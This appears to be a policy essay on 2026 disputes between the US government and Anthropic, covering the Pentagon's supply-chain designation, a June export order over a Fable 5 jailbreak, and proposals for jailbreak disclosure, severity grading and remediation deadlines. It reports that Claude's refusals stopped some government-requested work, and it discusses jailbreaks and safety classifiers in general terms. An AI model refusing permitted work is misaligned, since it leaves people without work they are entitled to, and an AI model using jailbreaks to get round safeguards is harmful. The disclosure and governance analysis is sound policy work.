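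### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The litigation over the "supply chain risk" label is the main test of how courts treat an AI company in a dispute with the government. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its contractual limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply its models on the grounds that they were essential to national security.

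Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump posted that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth posted that he was ordering the designation, that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and that the decision was "final".

The paperwork came after the posts. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote a four-page risk assessment dated 2 March, one working day later. A letter about the designation reached Anthropic on 4 March, the same day Michael emailed the company about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The formal determination, dated 3 March, did not arrive until 19 March, according to a court brief by Anthropic (2026). By then the company had sued. It had to go to two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes.

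On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public. Michael had written that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet the limits Anthropic insisted on had applied for two years, during which the Pentagon granted it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. After the designation, officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, which would be surprising if they believed it was a saboteur.

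Lin also applied the *Mathews* test and found a serious risk of error. Michael's main fear was that Anthropic could switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation, but Anthropic has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the Pentagon tests every new version before use. Michael repeated the claim in a declaration on 17 March but dropped it a week later. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. If Michael had shown Anthropic his reasoning, the company could have corrected the mistake before anyone acted on it.

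The Pentagon had also broken rules meant to prevent such mistakes. Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, not by the official negotiating with the company. Congress requires the Defense Secretary to tell its committees which milder measures he considered, but Hegseth discussed none in his six identical letters.

The D.C. Circuit decided the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), on 25 September and upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and such refusals had stopped work that government users requested. The two sides had also disagreed about whether their contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing military operation abroad. The Pentagon therefore could not be sure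 that Claude would perform as needed.

The majority thought the Pentagon had given Anthropic due process by promptly telling it about the exclusion and the reasons, and then letting it respond. On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Anthropic's lawyer had argued at the May hearing that a department unhappy with Claude could decline to buy it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

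### Why the courts disagreed

The statutes explain part of the difference. The statute in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The 2018 law in the D.C. Circuit case covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. A supplier that openly trains its model to refuse some orders fits the 2018 wording better. But Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to different threats. The 2018 law also lets an agency delay notice if "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action.

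The judges also read what seem to be the same events differently. Lin found that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model when Claude refused its requests, and that Anthropic had quickly helped to fix the problem. One Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in the military operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object.

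Lin's account of the technology is more convincing, since the government stopped defending Michael's main claim. The D.C. Circuit's result is less convincing on notice than on the definition of risk. Hegseth gave his ultimatum three days before the announcement, so he had time to send reasons with the announcement, and he planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. The Pentagon could fairly answer that it can't replace software overnight, however risky, which explains the six months but not why Anthropic had to wait for the reasons.

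On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). After Lin's ruling, Axios reported that the government would probably appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

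The D.C. Circuit case concerned what the Pentagon buys, directly or through contractors, and governments have wide freedom to choose their suppliers. Lin accepted that freedom but found that blacklisting Anthropic with every military contractor went far beyond it and amounted to regulation. Neither case was about banning a model from the market. The June export order was plainly regulation, so a judge would have reason to examine it more strictly than a purchasing decision. However, Congress gave suppliers an express right to challenge exclusions under the 2018 law but gave companies under export controls no comparable right.

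### Telling a security decision from a political one

Officials seldom admit that they are punishing a company, and an official who dislikes a company may still be right about the danger its model poses. The legal test for retaliation allows for mixed motives. The company has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government must then prove that it would have done the same thing anyway, not just that it could have.

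The simplest check is how the government treated similar products. In the supply-chain case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left distrust of the company as its only reason. The June order is less clear. EFF, which backed Anthropic in court over the designation, fairly complains that officials left similar models alone, but Mythos was better at building exploits.

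The first model to reach a dangerous level will be the only one at that level, so a fairer test of whether officials are singling out a company is how they treat the next model to reach it. Two weeks after the June order, officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that they were not concerned only with Anthropic. But they made that request before launch, whereas they sent Anthropic an order after its launch and threatened criminal penalties.

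Writing criteria before a dispute makes favouritism harder, because officials must apply the same criteria to companies they like. The Commerce Department had no published criteria for AI models in June, so neither Anthropic nor the officials could show whether the officials had followed their own rules.

Document dates are also useful evidence. All but one of the records the Pentagon produced to support the designation dated from 2 March or later, after Hegseth had announced the result. The exception was a contractor's background report from 26 February, two days after the ultimatum, which contained no evidence of the supposed risks. The government cited a Supreme Court case in which an agency had also favoured one outcome from the start, but Lin pointed out that the agency in that case had taken six weeks to reconsider.

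A judge could ask when the department evaluated Fable 5, what it found, and whether Lutnick had the results before he sent the June letter. If a sound evaluation existed by then, releasing its date and main findings would dispel much of the suspicion.

Retaliation could explain the June order, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it does. The department lifted its controls once Anthropic had trained a new filter, as a government worried about the jailbreak would. But a court has ruled that the same administration retaliated against Anthropic in February and March, so outsiders have good reason to ask for proof.

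### The government's objections

In the California case, government lawyers argued that judges should defer to the Pentagon's expertise in predicting supply chain risks. The D.C. Circuit majority was more receptive. It found that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", because it was his job to balance the risks of a new technology (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Thayer, who had filed a brief on the government's side, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses (2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

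Judges are poorly placed to say whether a jailbreak gives attackers more than they could get from GPT-5.5, but they can check whether officials asked that question before acting and responded to the company's evidence. Officials can also be wrong about technology. Michael's main claim about Claude was mistaken, and the people best able to correct it worked for Anthropic.

Disclosure can sometimes do harm. Officials may freeze a suspected terrorist group's money without warning, because the group would otherwise move it. A developer about to release an open-weight model might respond to a warning by publishing the weights at once, and nobody could recall them. In that case, officials could reasonably order a short delay to the release first and explain it afterwards.

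When a closed model runs on the developer's own servers, officials can show the developer their evidence without alerting its users. In June, officials had little reason to withhold Amazon's findings from Anthropic, since Amazon had already sent them to the company. Secrecy was not the obstacle in the supply-chain case either, since the government later filed its entire record on the court's public docket.

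Intelligence is harder to share. If officials learned from an intercepted message that a Chinese group was using Mythos, showing Anthropic the message could reveal how they intercepted it. Officials could still write an unclassified summary, let a judge read the original in private, or show it to company staff with security clearances. Anthropic had a facility clearance for classified work, so it may have had staff who could see such evidence.

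Courts are slow, which is a stronger reason not to rely on them alone. Lin blocked the February and March measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is fast for a court, but the June order lasted only 18 days. The final ruling took more than five months. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that in April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation it was reviewing, although it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm".

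Developers need a quick appeal within the government, to someone who did not make the decision. The Pentagon's procedure is a poor model because it was slow. Its March letter gave Anthropic 30 days to appeal being designated a supply chain risk, but the department did not reaffirm the designation until early June. Miller (2026) reports in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that Anthropic complained of hearing about this too late. For an export order, the appeal could go to an official at the State or Energy Department, which already review licence applications. That official would have a few days to decide and would have to answer the developer's evidence in writing.

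## Time to fix a problem, and emergency restrictions

An appeal is for a developer that thinks officials have made a mistake. If the model does have a fault, the developer mainly needs time to repair it. The signatories of the open letter asked for this time, but did not say how much, or what should happen to the model in the meantime.

A remediation period is a set time in which a developer may fix a reported problem before a restriction applies or becomes permanent. It should include:

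- a report specific enough for the developer to reproduce the problem
- a deadline that depends on how severe the problem is
- interim limits on the model while the developer works
- a retest against a standard that officials state at the start
- a date by which officials must answer once the developer says it has finished

A useful jailbreak report includes the model version, the exact prompts, the answers, and how often the technique works. Lutnick's letter of 12 June included none of these, and Anthropic knew what to look at only because it had seen Amazon's findings. Outside researchers often have no way to deliver a report. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step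 guidance on building a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them, and alert every affected developer and the government at the same time. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes giving a similar job to CAISI and the NSA, which would also reproduce each jailbreak and try it on other companies' models.

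Officials can scale a deadline to a problem's severity only if they have a way to grade it. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a fuller draft of its jailbreak scale. Assessors score a jailbreak on the four criteria, add up the scores and convert the total into a level from 0 to 4, each several times more serious than the one below. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond existing tools, it stays at level 0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic's tests put the "fix this code" jailbreak at level 0. To dispute that rating, an official would have to identify something that Fable 5 could do with the trick and GPT-5.5 could not.

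The draft sets no deadlines for fixing jailbreaks, although Anthropic promises to start work at once on the most severe ones. A government could add deadlines, for example 90 days at level 1, 30 days at level 2, a week at level 3 and a day at level 4. Developers would then have a reason to score jailbreaks of their own models low, so someone else should be able to check the scores.

For the retest, officials could require that the reported jailbreak and close variants of it fail at least 99% of the time. They can't require that every jailbreak fail, because nobody can yet build a model that is impossible to jailbreak, as Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. A model held back until then would never return. At a 99% failure rate, someone who tries 50 times has a 39% chance of getting through at least once, if each attempt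 is independent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). That chance is tolerable if the jailbreak helps people find minor software bugs, but far too high if it helps them make a pandemic virus.

Officials also need a deadline, or a developer could wait months after finishing its repair. The rule should state what happens if they miss it. A restriction over a modest fault could lapse, while one over a severe fault could continue but go automatically to a more senior official.

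### Between doing nothing and a ban

While the developer works on a repair, officials can choose among several interim limits:

| Measure | Whom or what it stops | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Attackers whom the developer spots | Some harm may happen first |
| A pause on new users | People who sign up to try a newly published trick | Attackers who already have accounts keep them |
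| Switching off one capability | The reported kind of misuse | Honest users lose the capability too |
| Verified users only | Anonymous attackers | Identity checks take time to build, and thieves can steal accounts |
| Full suspension | All use through the developer | Everyone loses the model |

CNAS has a similar ladder of measures, from patching the jailbreak to identity checks to cutting off public access, with stronger measures for higher risks. The order of the middle measures is debatable. For example, pausing new sign-ups causes little disruption, but it would be useless against a group that signed up on launch day.

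Anthropic could have used at least two of the measures within hours. It says it was already keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. It could have searched that data for the trick Amazon described, and it could have set its filters to send every code-repair request to the weaker Opus 4.8.

The June order barred only foreign nationals, so in principle it was a form of verified access, but Anthropic had no time to build the nationality check this required. The legal tool was also part of the problem. An export control regulates who may receive a technology, which suits identity checks. Officials who want a developer to switch off one function would probably need the developer's agreement or a law written for that purpose.

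### How the June ban ended

Anthropic's technical fix was a new classifier, a small AI system that blocks requests and answers that look dangerous. The company acknowledged in a post, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, that some routine coding and debugging would go to Opus 4.8 in the near term. A supposed failure of the old safeguards had led to the order, but according to Anthropic, researchers from the Commerce Department's CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

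Anthropic also set up a process for handling later jailbreaks. Besides drafting the severity scale, it said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting software flaws, where researchers can submit hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the programme unusually transparent because anyone can take part without signing a non-disclosure agreement and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. But the programme pays nothing and covers only hacking jailbreaks. Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks on biological and chemical weapons still forbids participants from disclosing problems without consent, even after they are resolved.

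It is much less clear what the government required. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that US officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns. Wingrove and Metz could not establish what steps would satisfy the officials. In his letter of 26 June, which let approved organisations use Mythos 5, Lutnick relied on an evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Axios. Diversion means that a controlled technology reaches people who should not have it. Lutnick cited diversion risks again when he withdrew all the controls on 30 June.

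*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, according to the 30 June letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose restrictions if circumstances changed or the company failed to meet its commitments.

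These are poor terms for ending a restriction. Both sides could probably agree on whether Anthropic had reported malicious activity, but an official could treat the next narrow jailbreak as proof that the company had not addressed risks "proactively". Protocols for future models also have little to do with a fault in Fable 5. Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer and includes giving officials earlier access to new models, showing them its reports on attackers before publication, and providing a share of its computing power for government research. The company presents these as partly existing cooperation and partly its own new proposals, and there is no public evidence that officials demanded them. But a company whose best product is offline is in a weak position to refuse demands. The conditions for lifting a restriction should concern only the problem that led to it.

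### Whether the repair needed a shutdown

Anthropic could have repaired the classifier without taking the models offline. The classifier runs on servers that Anthropic controls, and the company said it would keep adjusting it while people used Fable 5. A temporary block on code repair would have annoyed many programmers for two weeks, but everyone else could have kept using the model. The classifier was also irrelevant to Mythos 5, which came back first because officials approved a list of users. They could have drawn up that list on 12 June, when only a small number of Glasswing partners had the model.

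Sacks replies that the administration did ask for a fix first and that Amodei refused. He wrote that "the ball is in Anthropic's court" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites Politico reporting that gives this some support. According to that reporting, Amodei argued on several calls that the bypass was narrow, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him on one of them that he was making a bad decision. But a source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had heard nothing about a national security threat before the 90-minute demand.

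The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Officials may well have asked for a fix, but no company can train and test a new classifier in 90 minutes, or even in the few hours officials described. A demand to fix the model by that evening was in practice a demand to withdraw it. Anthropic could have offered a temporary block, but nobody has reported that it did. If Amodei refused even that because he saw nothing to fix, the officials have a fair complaint. thezvi thinks the ban was foolish, but that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down.

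Without the shutdown, Anthropic might never have trained the classifier, because the company considers the behaviour harmless and the classifier gets in the way of useful work. This may be more an argument against the classifier than for the shutdown. If the trick gave attackers nothing they could not get from GPT-5.5, the right response was to leave Fable 5 alone.

With a remediation period, officials could have sent Anthropic the report on Friday morning and asked for a temporary block by that evening. CAISI could have spent the weekend trying the trick on Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. On Monday, officials would have dropped the matter or given Anthropic two weeks to build something better. If the company had refused the block, they could still have ordered a suspension on Friday night, and there would have been a written record of who asked for what.

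A remediation period would also improve the incentives to report flaws. If a call to the White House can take a competitor's product off the market within a day, some company will eventually call for that purpose, though no one has shown that Amazon or the other companies that contacted officials in June wanted to hurt Anthropic. Nolan reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, worried that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models.

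### Deadlines for software, drugs and aircraft

Security researchers had a system for handling software flaws long before there were jailbreaks. In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes the details after a deadline. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. Its *90+30 policy* allows up to 14 more days if a patch is nearly ready. When a maker meets the deadline, the team normally waits 30 days after the patch before publishing, so that people can install it. The 90-day limit was still in force this autumn. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists a deadline of 28 January 2027 for flaws that the team reported to Apple on 30 October 2026.

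Google Project Zero (2019) lists deadline extensions in only 10 of 2,103 cases, including 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors. It also reports that one company's response became 40% faster over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These are the team's own figures and its best examples, but they make it plausible that a firm deadline speeds up repairs without a ban on the product.

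Ninety days would be too long to allow for fixing most serious jailbreaks. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that security researcher Himanshu Anand argues the 90-day window no longer suits even ordinary software, partly because the person who reports a flaw is now less likely to be the only one who has found it. The same is true of jailbreaks, which can be found quickly. According to CNAS, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours in April 2026.

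Developers of hosted models can also fix problems faster than most software makers. When Microsoft patches Windows, millions of owners have to install the update, and attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes. Anthropic can change a classifier on its own servers for every user at once, and nobody outside the company receives a copy to study.

The penalty for missing a deadline also has to be different for AI models. A software maker that misses its deadline faces publication of the flaw, which at least lets users protect themselves. Users of an AI model can do nothing about a published jailbreak, and attackers can try it immediately. If a developer misses the deadline for fixing a dangerous jailbreak, a stricter interim limit is better than publication.

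The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop a drug trial with a clinical hold. Its regulations require officials to try to settle the problem with the company first, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. Officials can impose the hold by telephone, but must briefly explain it at the time and send a full written explanation within 30 days. A hold can also be partial, covering only the highest dose, for example. Once the company has answered every point, the FDA has 30 days to lift the hold or explain in writing why it will not. If the FDA misses that deadline, the trial still can't resume, because the law gives safety priority over the company's schedule.

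Of the three systems, the FDA's clinical hold rules are the closest to what an AI developer needs, because they require reasons, allow partial measures and set a deadline for an answer. But the time limits are too long. If the Commerce Department had followed them in June, it could have sent Anthropic its full reasons as late as 12 July, after the ban was over. A clinical hold also applies to a drug that is not yet on the market, so it is a better guide to delaying a new model than to withdrawing one that people already rely on.

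The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of leaving a product in use while its maker fixes it. In October 2018 a nearly new MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after its flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines to remind pilots how to respond, and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. That December, the FAA estimated internally that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

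The FAA grounded the plane on 13 March, after China and the European Union had done so. It issued the order without public comment, based on satellite tracking data and evidence from the wreckage that linked the two crashes. US law allows such emergency orders but requires the FAA to begin a regular proceeding immediately. In August 2020 the FAA published a draft of the required repairs, which included comparing the readings of both sensors, and gave the public 45 days to comment. About 230 people and organisations responded. The FAA published its final requirements and lifted the order in November 2020, 20 months after the grounding.

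The FAA mistakenly relied on a weak interim measure in 2018. Giving Boeing time for the repair was reasonable only if pilots could handle the fault until then, and the second crash showed that they could not reliably do so. Officials who give AI developers time to fix a problem should therefore test the temporary block as well as the final repair.

The sequence the FAA followed in 2019 and 2020 is worth copying because the agency acted in the emergency without public comment, then took comments on the repair. A 45-day comment period would be far too long for a single classifier, which the developer may change again within a week. CAISI could instead publish a short summary of its retest that doesn't reveal how the jailbreak works, so that outsiders could object if the standard looked too weak.

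### Flaws that attackers are already using

Google's Project Zero shortens its deadline from 90 days to 7 when attackers are already using a flaw. Google says every extra day exposes more devices and accounts. It adds that a maker that can't patch in a week can usually still publish advice on temporary measures, such as disabling a service or restricting access. Project Zero once let a 7-day deadline run to 23 days for a flaw in Windows. European law is stricter about reporting than about repair. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to report, within 24 or 72 hours, flaws that attackers are using, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026).

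The developer of a hosted AI model can close accounts and switch off a capability the same day, so even a week is too long to do nothing. Semafor reported in June that the US government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak Amazon found, though the evidence for this was unclear. If the suspicion was sound, it was the government's best argument for acting quickly. But Anthropic says the White House never raised it, although the company might have been able to confirm the suspicion and identify the accounts from its records of Fable 5's first three days. If Anthropic's account is right, officials gave up the quickest way to stop the group.

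### Dangers that a patch cannot remove

Sometimes a restricted model has no fault to fix. This was the case in June if the real concern was the one an official described to Axios, that the government's own defences might not be ready for a model as capable as Mythos. A deadline for Anthropic would then make no sense, because the engineers patching government computers are the ones who need time.

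The natural remedy is to allow access only to verified users. Anthropic's draft takes a similar approach, saying that Fable 5 will block exploit-building and other risky security work "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors". The draft also lets assessors raise a jailbreak's severity if nobody can fix the cause soon.

A restriction of this kind needs an end date that does not depend on fixing the model. Officials could name the systems they want to protect, report every month or two on how many have been patched, and lift the restriction when all of them have been. They should also lift it once attackers can get the same ability from an open-weight model, which anyone can download. UK AISI estimated that open-weight models trail the leading models by 4 to 7 months in hacking, which is a reasonable upper limit for most such restrictions. A model that could help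 someone make a pandemic virus might justify a much longer restriction, provided no open-weight model could do the same.

### Models that nobody can recall

A remediation period for an open-weight model is useful only before release. Afterwards, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone delete the old one, and users can remove the safeguards from either. Reddie notes that open-weight models have so far escaped US export restrictions because nobody can contain them once they are public. This is a good reason to test models before release rather than try to control them afterwards.

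A simple calculation shows how much longer a delay this can justify. Suppose that *p* is the chance that a model is dangerous, *s* is the chance that further testing would reveal it, *L* is the loss that officials could then prevent, and *c* is the cost of each day's delay. A delay of *d* days is worthwhile if

*p* × *s* × *L* > *c* × *d*

In an invented example, a model has a 1% chance of being dangerous, testing has a 50% chance of revealing the danger if it exists, the loss would be $10 billion, and each day of delay costs $1 million. Testing would prevent an expected loss of $50 million, so officials could justify a delay of up to 50 days before the developer publishes the weights. If the developer instead kept the model on its own servers and could withdraw it within a week of trouble, after only 2% of the loss had occurred, testing before release would prevent only that 2%. The expected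 loss prevented would fall to $1 million, which would justify a delay of up to one day.

The calculation assumes that the tests will happen. If officials delay a release and then leave the model in a queue, they have banned it without saying so. A developer of open weights should get a start date for the tests, a list of what testers will look for, and a date for the answer. If the tests reveal a dangerous ability, the developer would have to retrain the model without it or keep the weights private, because users can remove even an improved refusal filter.

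### When officials can act at once

An immediate restriction prevents only the harm that would happen before the deadline for fixing the problem, because officials can still restrict the model at the deadline to prevent later harm. They should therefore act immediately only if they have specific evidence that serious harm is likely before then, or that the developer is about to do something irreversible, such as publishing the model's weights. Even then, they should restrict the model only if no milder measure would be enough, or the developer has refused to adopt one that would be. The restriction must also be effective, which it won't be if attackers can easily switch to another model.

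A hosted model that was giving strangers usable instructions for a pandemic virus would meet these conditions within minutes if no filter could stop it. Fable 5 probably did not meet them. Amazon's report did not show that serious harm was close, a temporary block was available, and attackers could have used GPT-5.5 instead. Amodei's alleged refusal is the strongest point in the government's favour, but even that would have justified ordering a block on code repair before a complete shutdown.

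The obligations after an emergency order should begin immediately. A workable schedule might be:

1. With the order, officials give the developer a short written reason and name the version of the model.
2. Within three days, they hand over the evidence they can share and state the standard for a retest.
3. Within seven days, they decide whether a milder measure would now be enough.
4. Within five days of the developer's repair, they retest the model and answer in writing.
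5. After 30 days, the order lapses unless an official who did not issue it renews it and publishes the reasons.

Requiring officials to state a standard by the third day would give them a reason to work it out before they acted. They would have had to decide by June 19 whether a block on code repair was enough to bring Fable 5 back. The five-day limit for a retest is tight, and CAISI would need more staff to meet it. If CAISI could not meet it, the restriction should drop to a milder measure while the developer waits, because a shortage of testers could otherwise keep a repaired model offline. This should not apply where the danger is as grave as a pandemic.

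## How encryption, hacking tools, pathogen research and satellite images were restricted

Since the 1990s, the US government has restricted encryption software, hacking tools, research on dangerous pathogens and satellite images on security grounds. These cases differ in what criterion officials used, who chose it, whether the public could read it, whether the people affected could respond, and the outcome. The control on hacking tools is the closest precedent for restricting an AI model that can exploit software flaws. The satellite rule comes closest to making marginal risk a legal test.

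### Encryption

In the early 1990s the State Department classed most encryption software as a munition, so American companies needed a licence to export it. The NSA advised on these licences and had a stake in them, because part of its job is to read foreign messages.

In practice, export approval depended mainly on the length of the key. The limits were clear, but officials raised them too slowly. From 1992 companies could get quick approval for mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. Netscape therefore offered a browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and one with 40-bit keys abroad. In 1995 a researcher in France broke a message protected by a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 workstations. At the end of 1996 the government offered to let companies export 56-bit products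 if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. Less than two years later, the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in less than three days.

For stronger products, officials decided case by case whether an export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method. According to the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), the State Department told him that he needed a licence for the source code (the text of a program as people write it), a set of instructions in English and his scientific paper. It dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued.

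The Commerce Department took over licensing of encryption exports in December 1996. It had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. A rejected applicant could appeal within the department but not to a court. Other software could qualify for an exception if it was already available from foreign sources, but encryption could not.

In May 1999 two of the three judges ruled for Bernstein. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as economists use graphs. She therefore considered the licence requirement a "prior restraint", an advance restriction on speech, which American courts rarely allow. The Supreme Court had accepted such restraints only if they had a short, fixed time limit, allowed quick review by a court, and required the government to go to court and prove its case. Fletcher found that the encryption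 rules did not meet this standard. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, arguing that most people who export encryption code want it to make a computer do something, not to convey an idea.

The decision has less legal force than its fame suggests. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) warned that whether the decision would remain the law was "a huge 'if'". Within five months the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before that panel ruled. In 2000 another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the licensing rules were lawful.

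Congress had meanwhile asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review the policy. In 1996 the 13 members of its 16-member committee who had security clearances concluded that the country could reasonably debate encryption policy without classified information. This undercut officials who told critics that they would agree with the policy if they knew the secrets. The committee recommended gradually loosening the controls but keeping some. It also recorded a complaint from companies that they were "effectively at the mercy of the export control regulators" and so had good reason not to criticise them in public.

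In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export retail encryption products of any strength to most countries after a single technical review. It also let people publish source code online if they notified the government. Bernstein's lawsuit added pressure, but commercial interests probably mattered more. Foreign companies already sold strong encryption, and online shops needed it to protect card numbers.

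### Hacking tools

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls. In December 2013 its members agreed to control products connected with "intrusion software", meaning software that gets past a device's defences to take its data or make it run someone else's instructions. They had good reason, since European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. To protect security researchers, the members left intrusion software itself uncontrolled. They controlled only the products that create, deliver or operate it, and the "technology" for developing it. But in export law, "technology" includes knowledge, such as a written explanation of how to exploit a flaw.

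Each country carries out the agreement under its own laws. BIS, the US export-control bureau, published a draft rule in May 2015 and gave the public 60 days to comment. Companies would have needed a licence to export covered tools to any country except Canada. BIS would normally have refused a licence for tools that exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker. If a researcher in Texas found such a flaw in a South Korean phone and wrote a short program to prove it, the researcher could have needed a licence to send the program to the manufacturer or to explain it to a French colleague in the same office.

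BIS received more than 250 comments, most of them critical. Google wrote that it might need tens of thousands of licences. Other commenters explained that companies under attack exchange samples and techniques across borders within hours, and could not wait weeks for permission. BIS could not solve the problem by rewording its draft, because much of it came from the international text. In 2016 the United States asked the other members to renegotiate that text. Moussouris, who read Amazon's report on Fable 5 ten years later, joined the US delegation as a technical expert.

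In December 2017 the members agreed to exclude technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". BIS adopted these exclusions in an interim rule in October 2021 and created a licence exception that lets companies export the remaining controlled items to most destinations. The exception does not apply if an exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without its owner's permission. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) says the exception depends so much on the facts of each case that only a narrow set of exports could benefit. BIS took comments again, and the changes came into force on 7 March 2022, about seven weeks later than planned. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, BIS has since made the rule final.

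Of the four cases, the one on hacking tools gave the people affected the best chance to respond. They could read the draft rule, and their objections changed both American and international rules. But the US rule took effect more than eight years after the 2013 agreement, and the spyware trade grew in the meantime.

The Commerce Department could already act against a single company without the new rule. In November 2021 it added NSO Group, an Israeli spyware maker, to a public list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. It published the decision and explained that NSO had supplied spyware that foreign governments used against journalists and activists. The department could have been as open about its order against Anthropic in June 2026.

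### Pathogen research

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the work, and the teams had sent their papers to the journals *Science* and *Nature*.

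In December 2011 a federal advisory board of outside experts recommended publishing the results without the details of the methods. The board had a general definition of worrying research but no settled rule for when to withhold part of a paper, and there was no system for giving the missing details to scientists who needed them. The two teams revised their papers and explained to the board, among other things, that ferrets rarely died after catching Fouchier's virus through the air. In March 2012 the board voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. The Dutch government also made Fouchier get an export licence for his paper, which he did under protest. Both papers had appeared in full by June.

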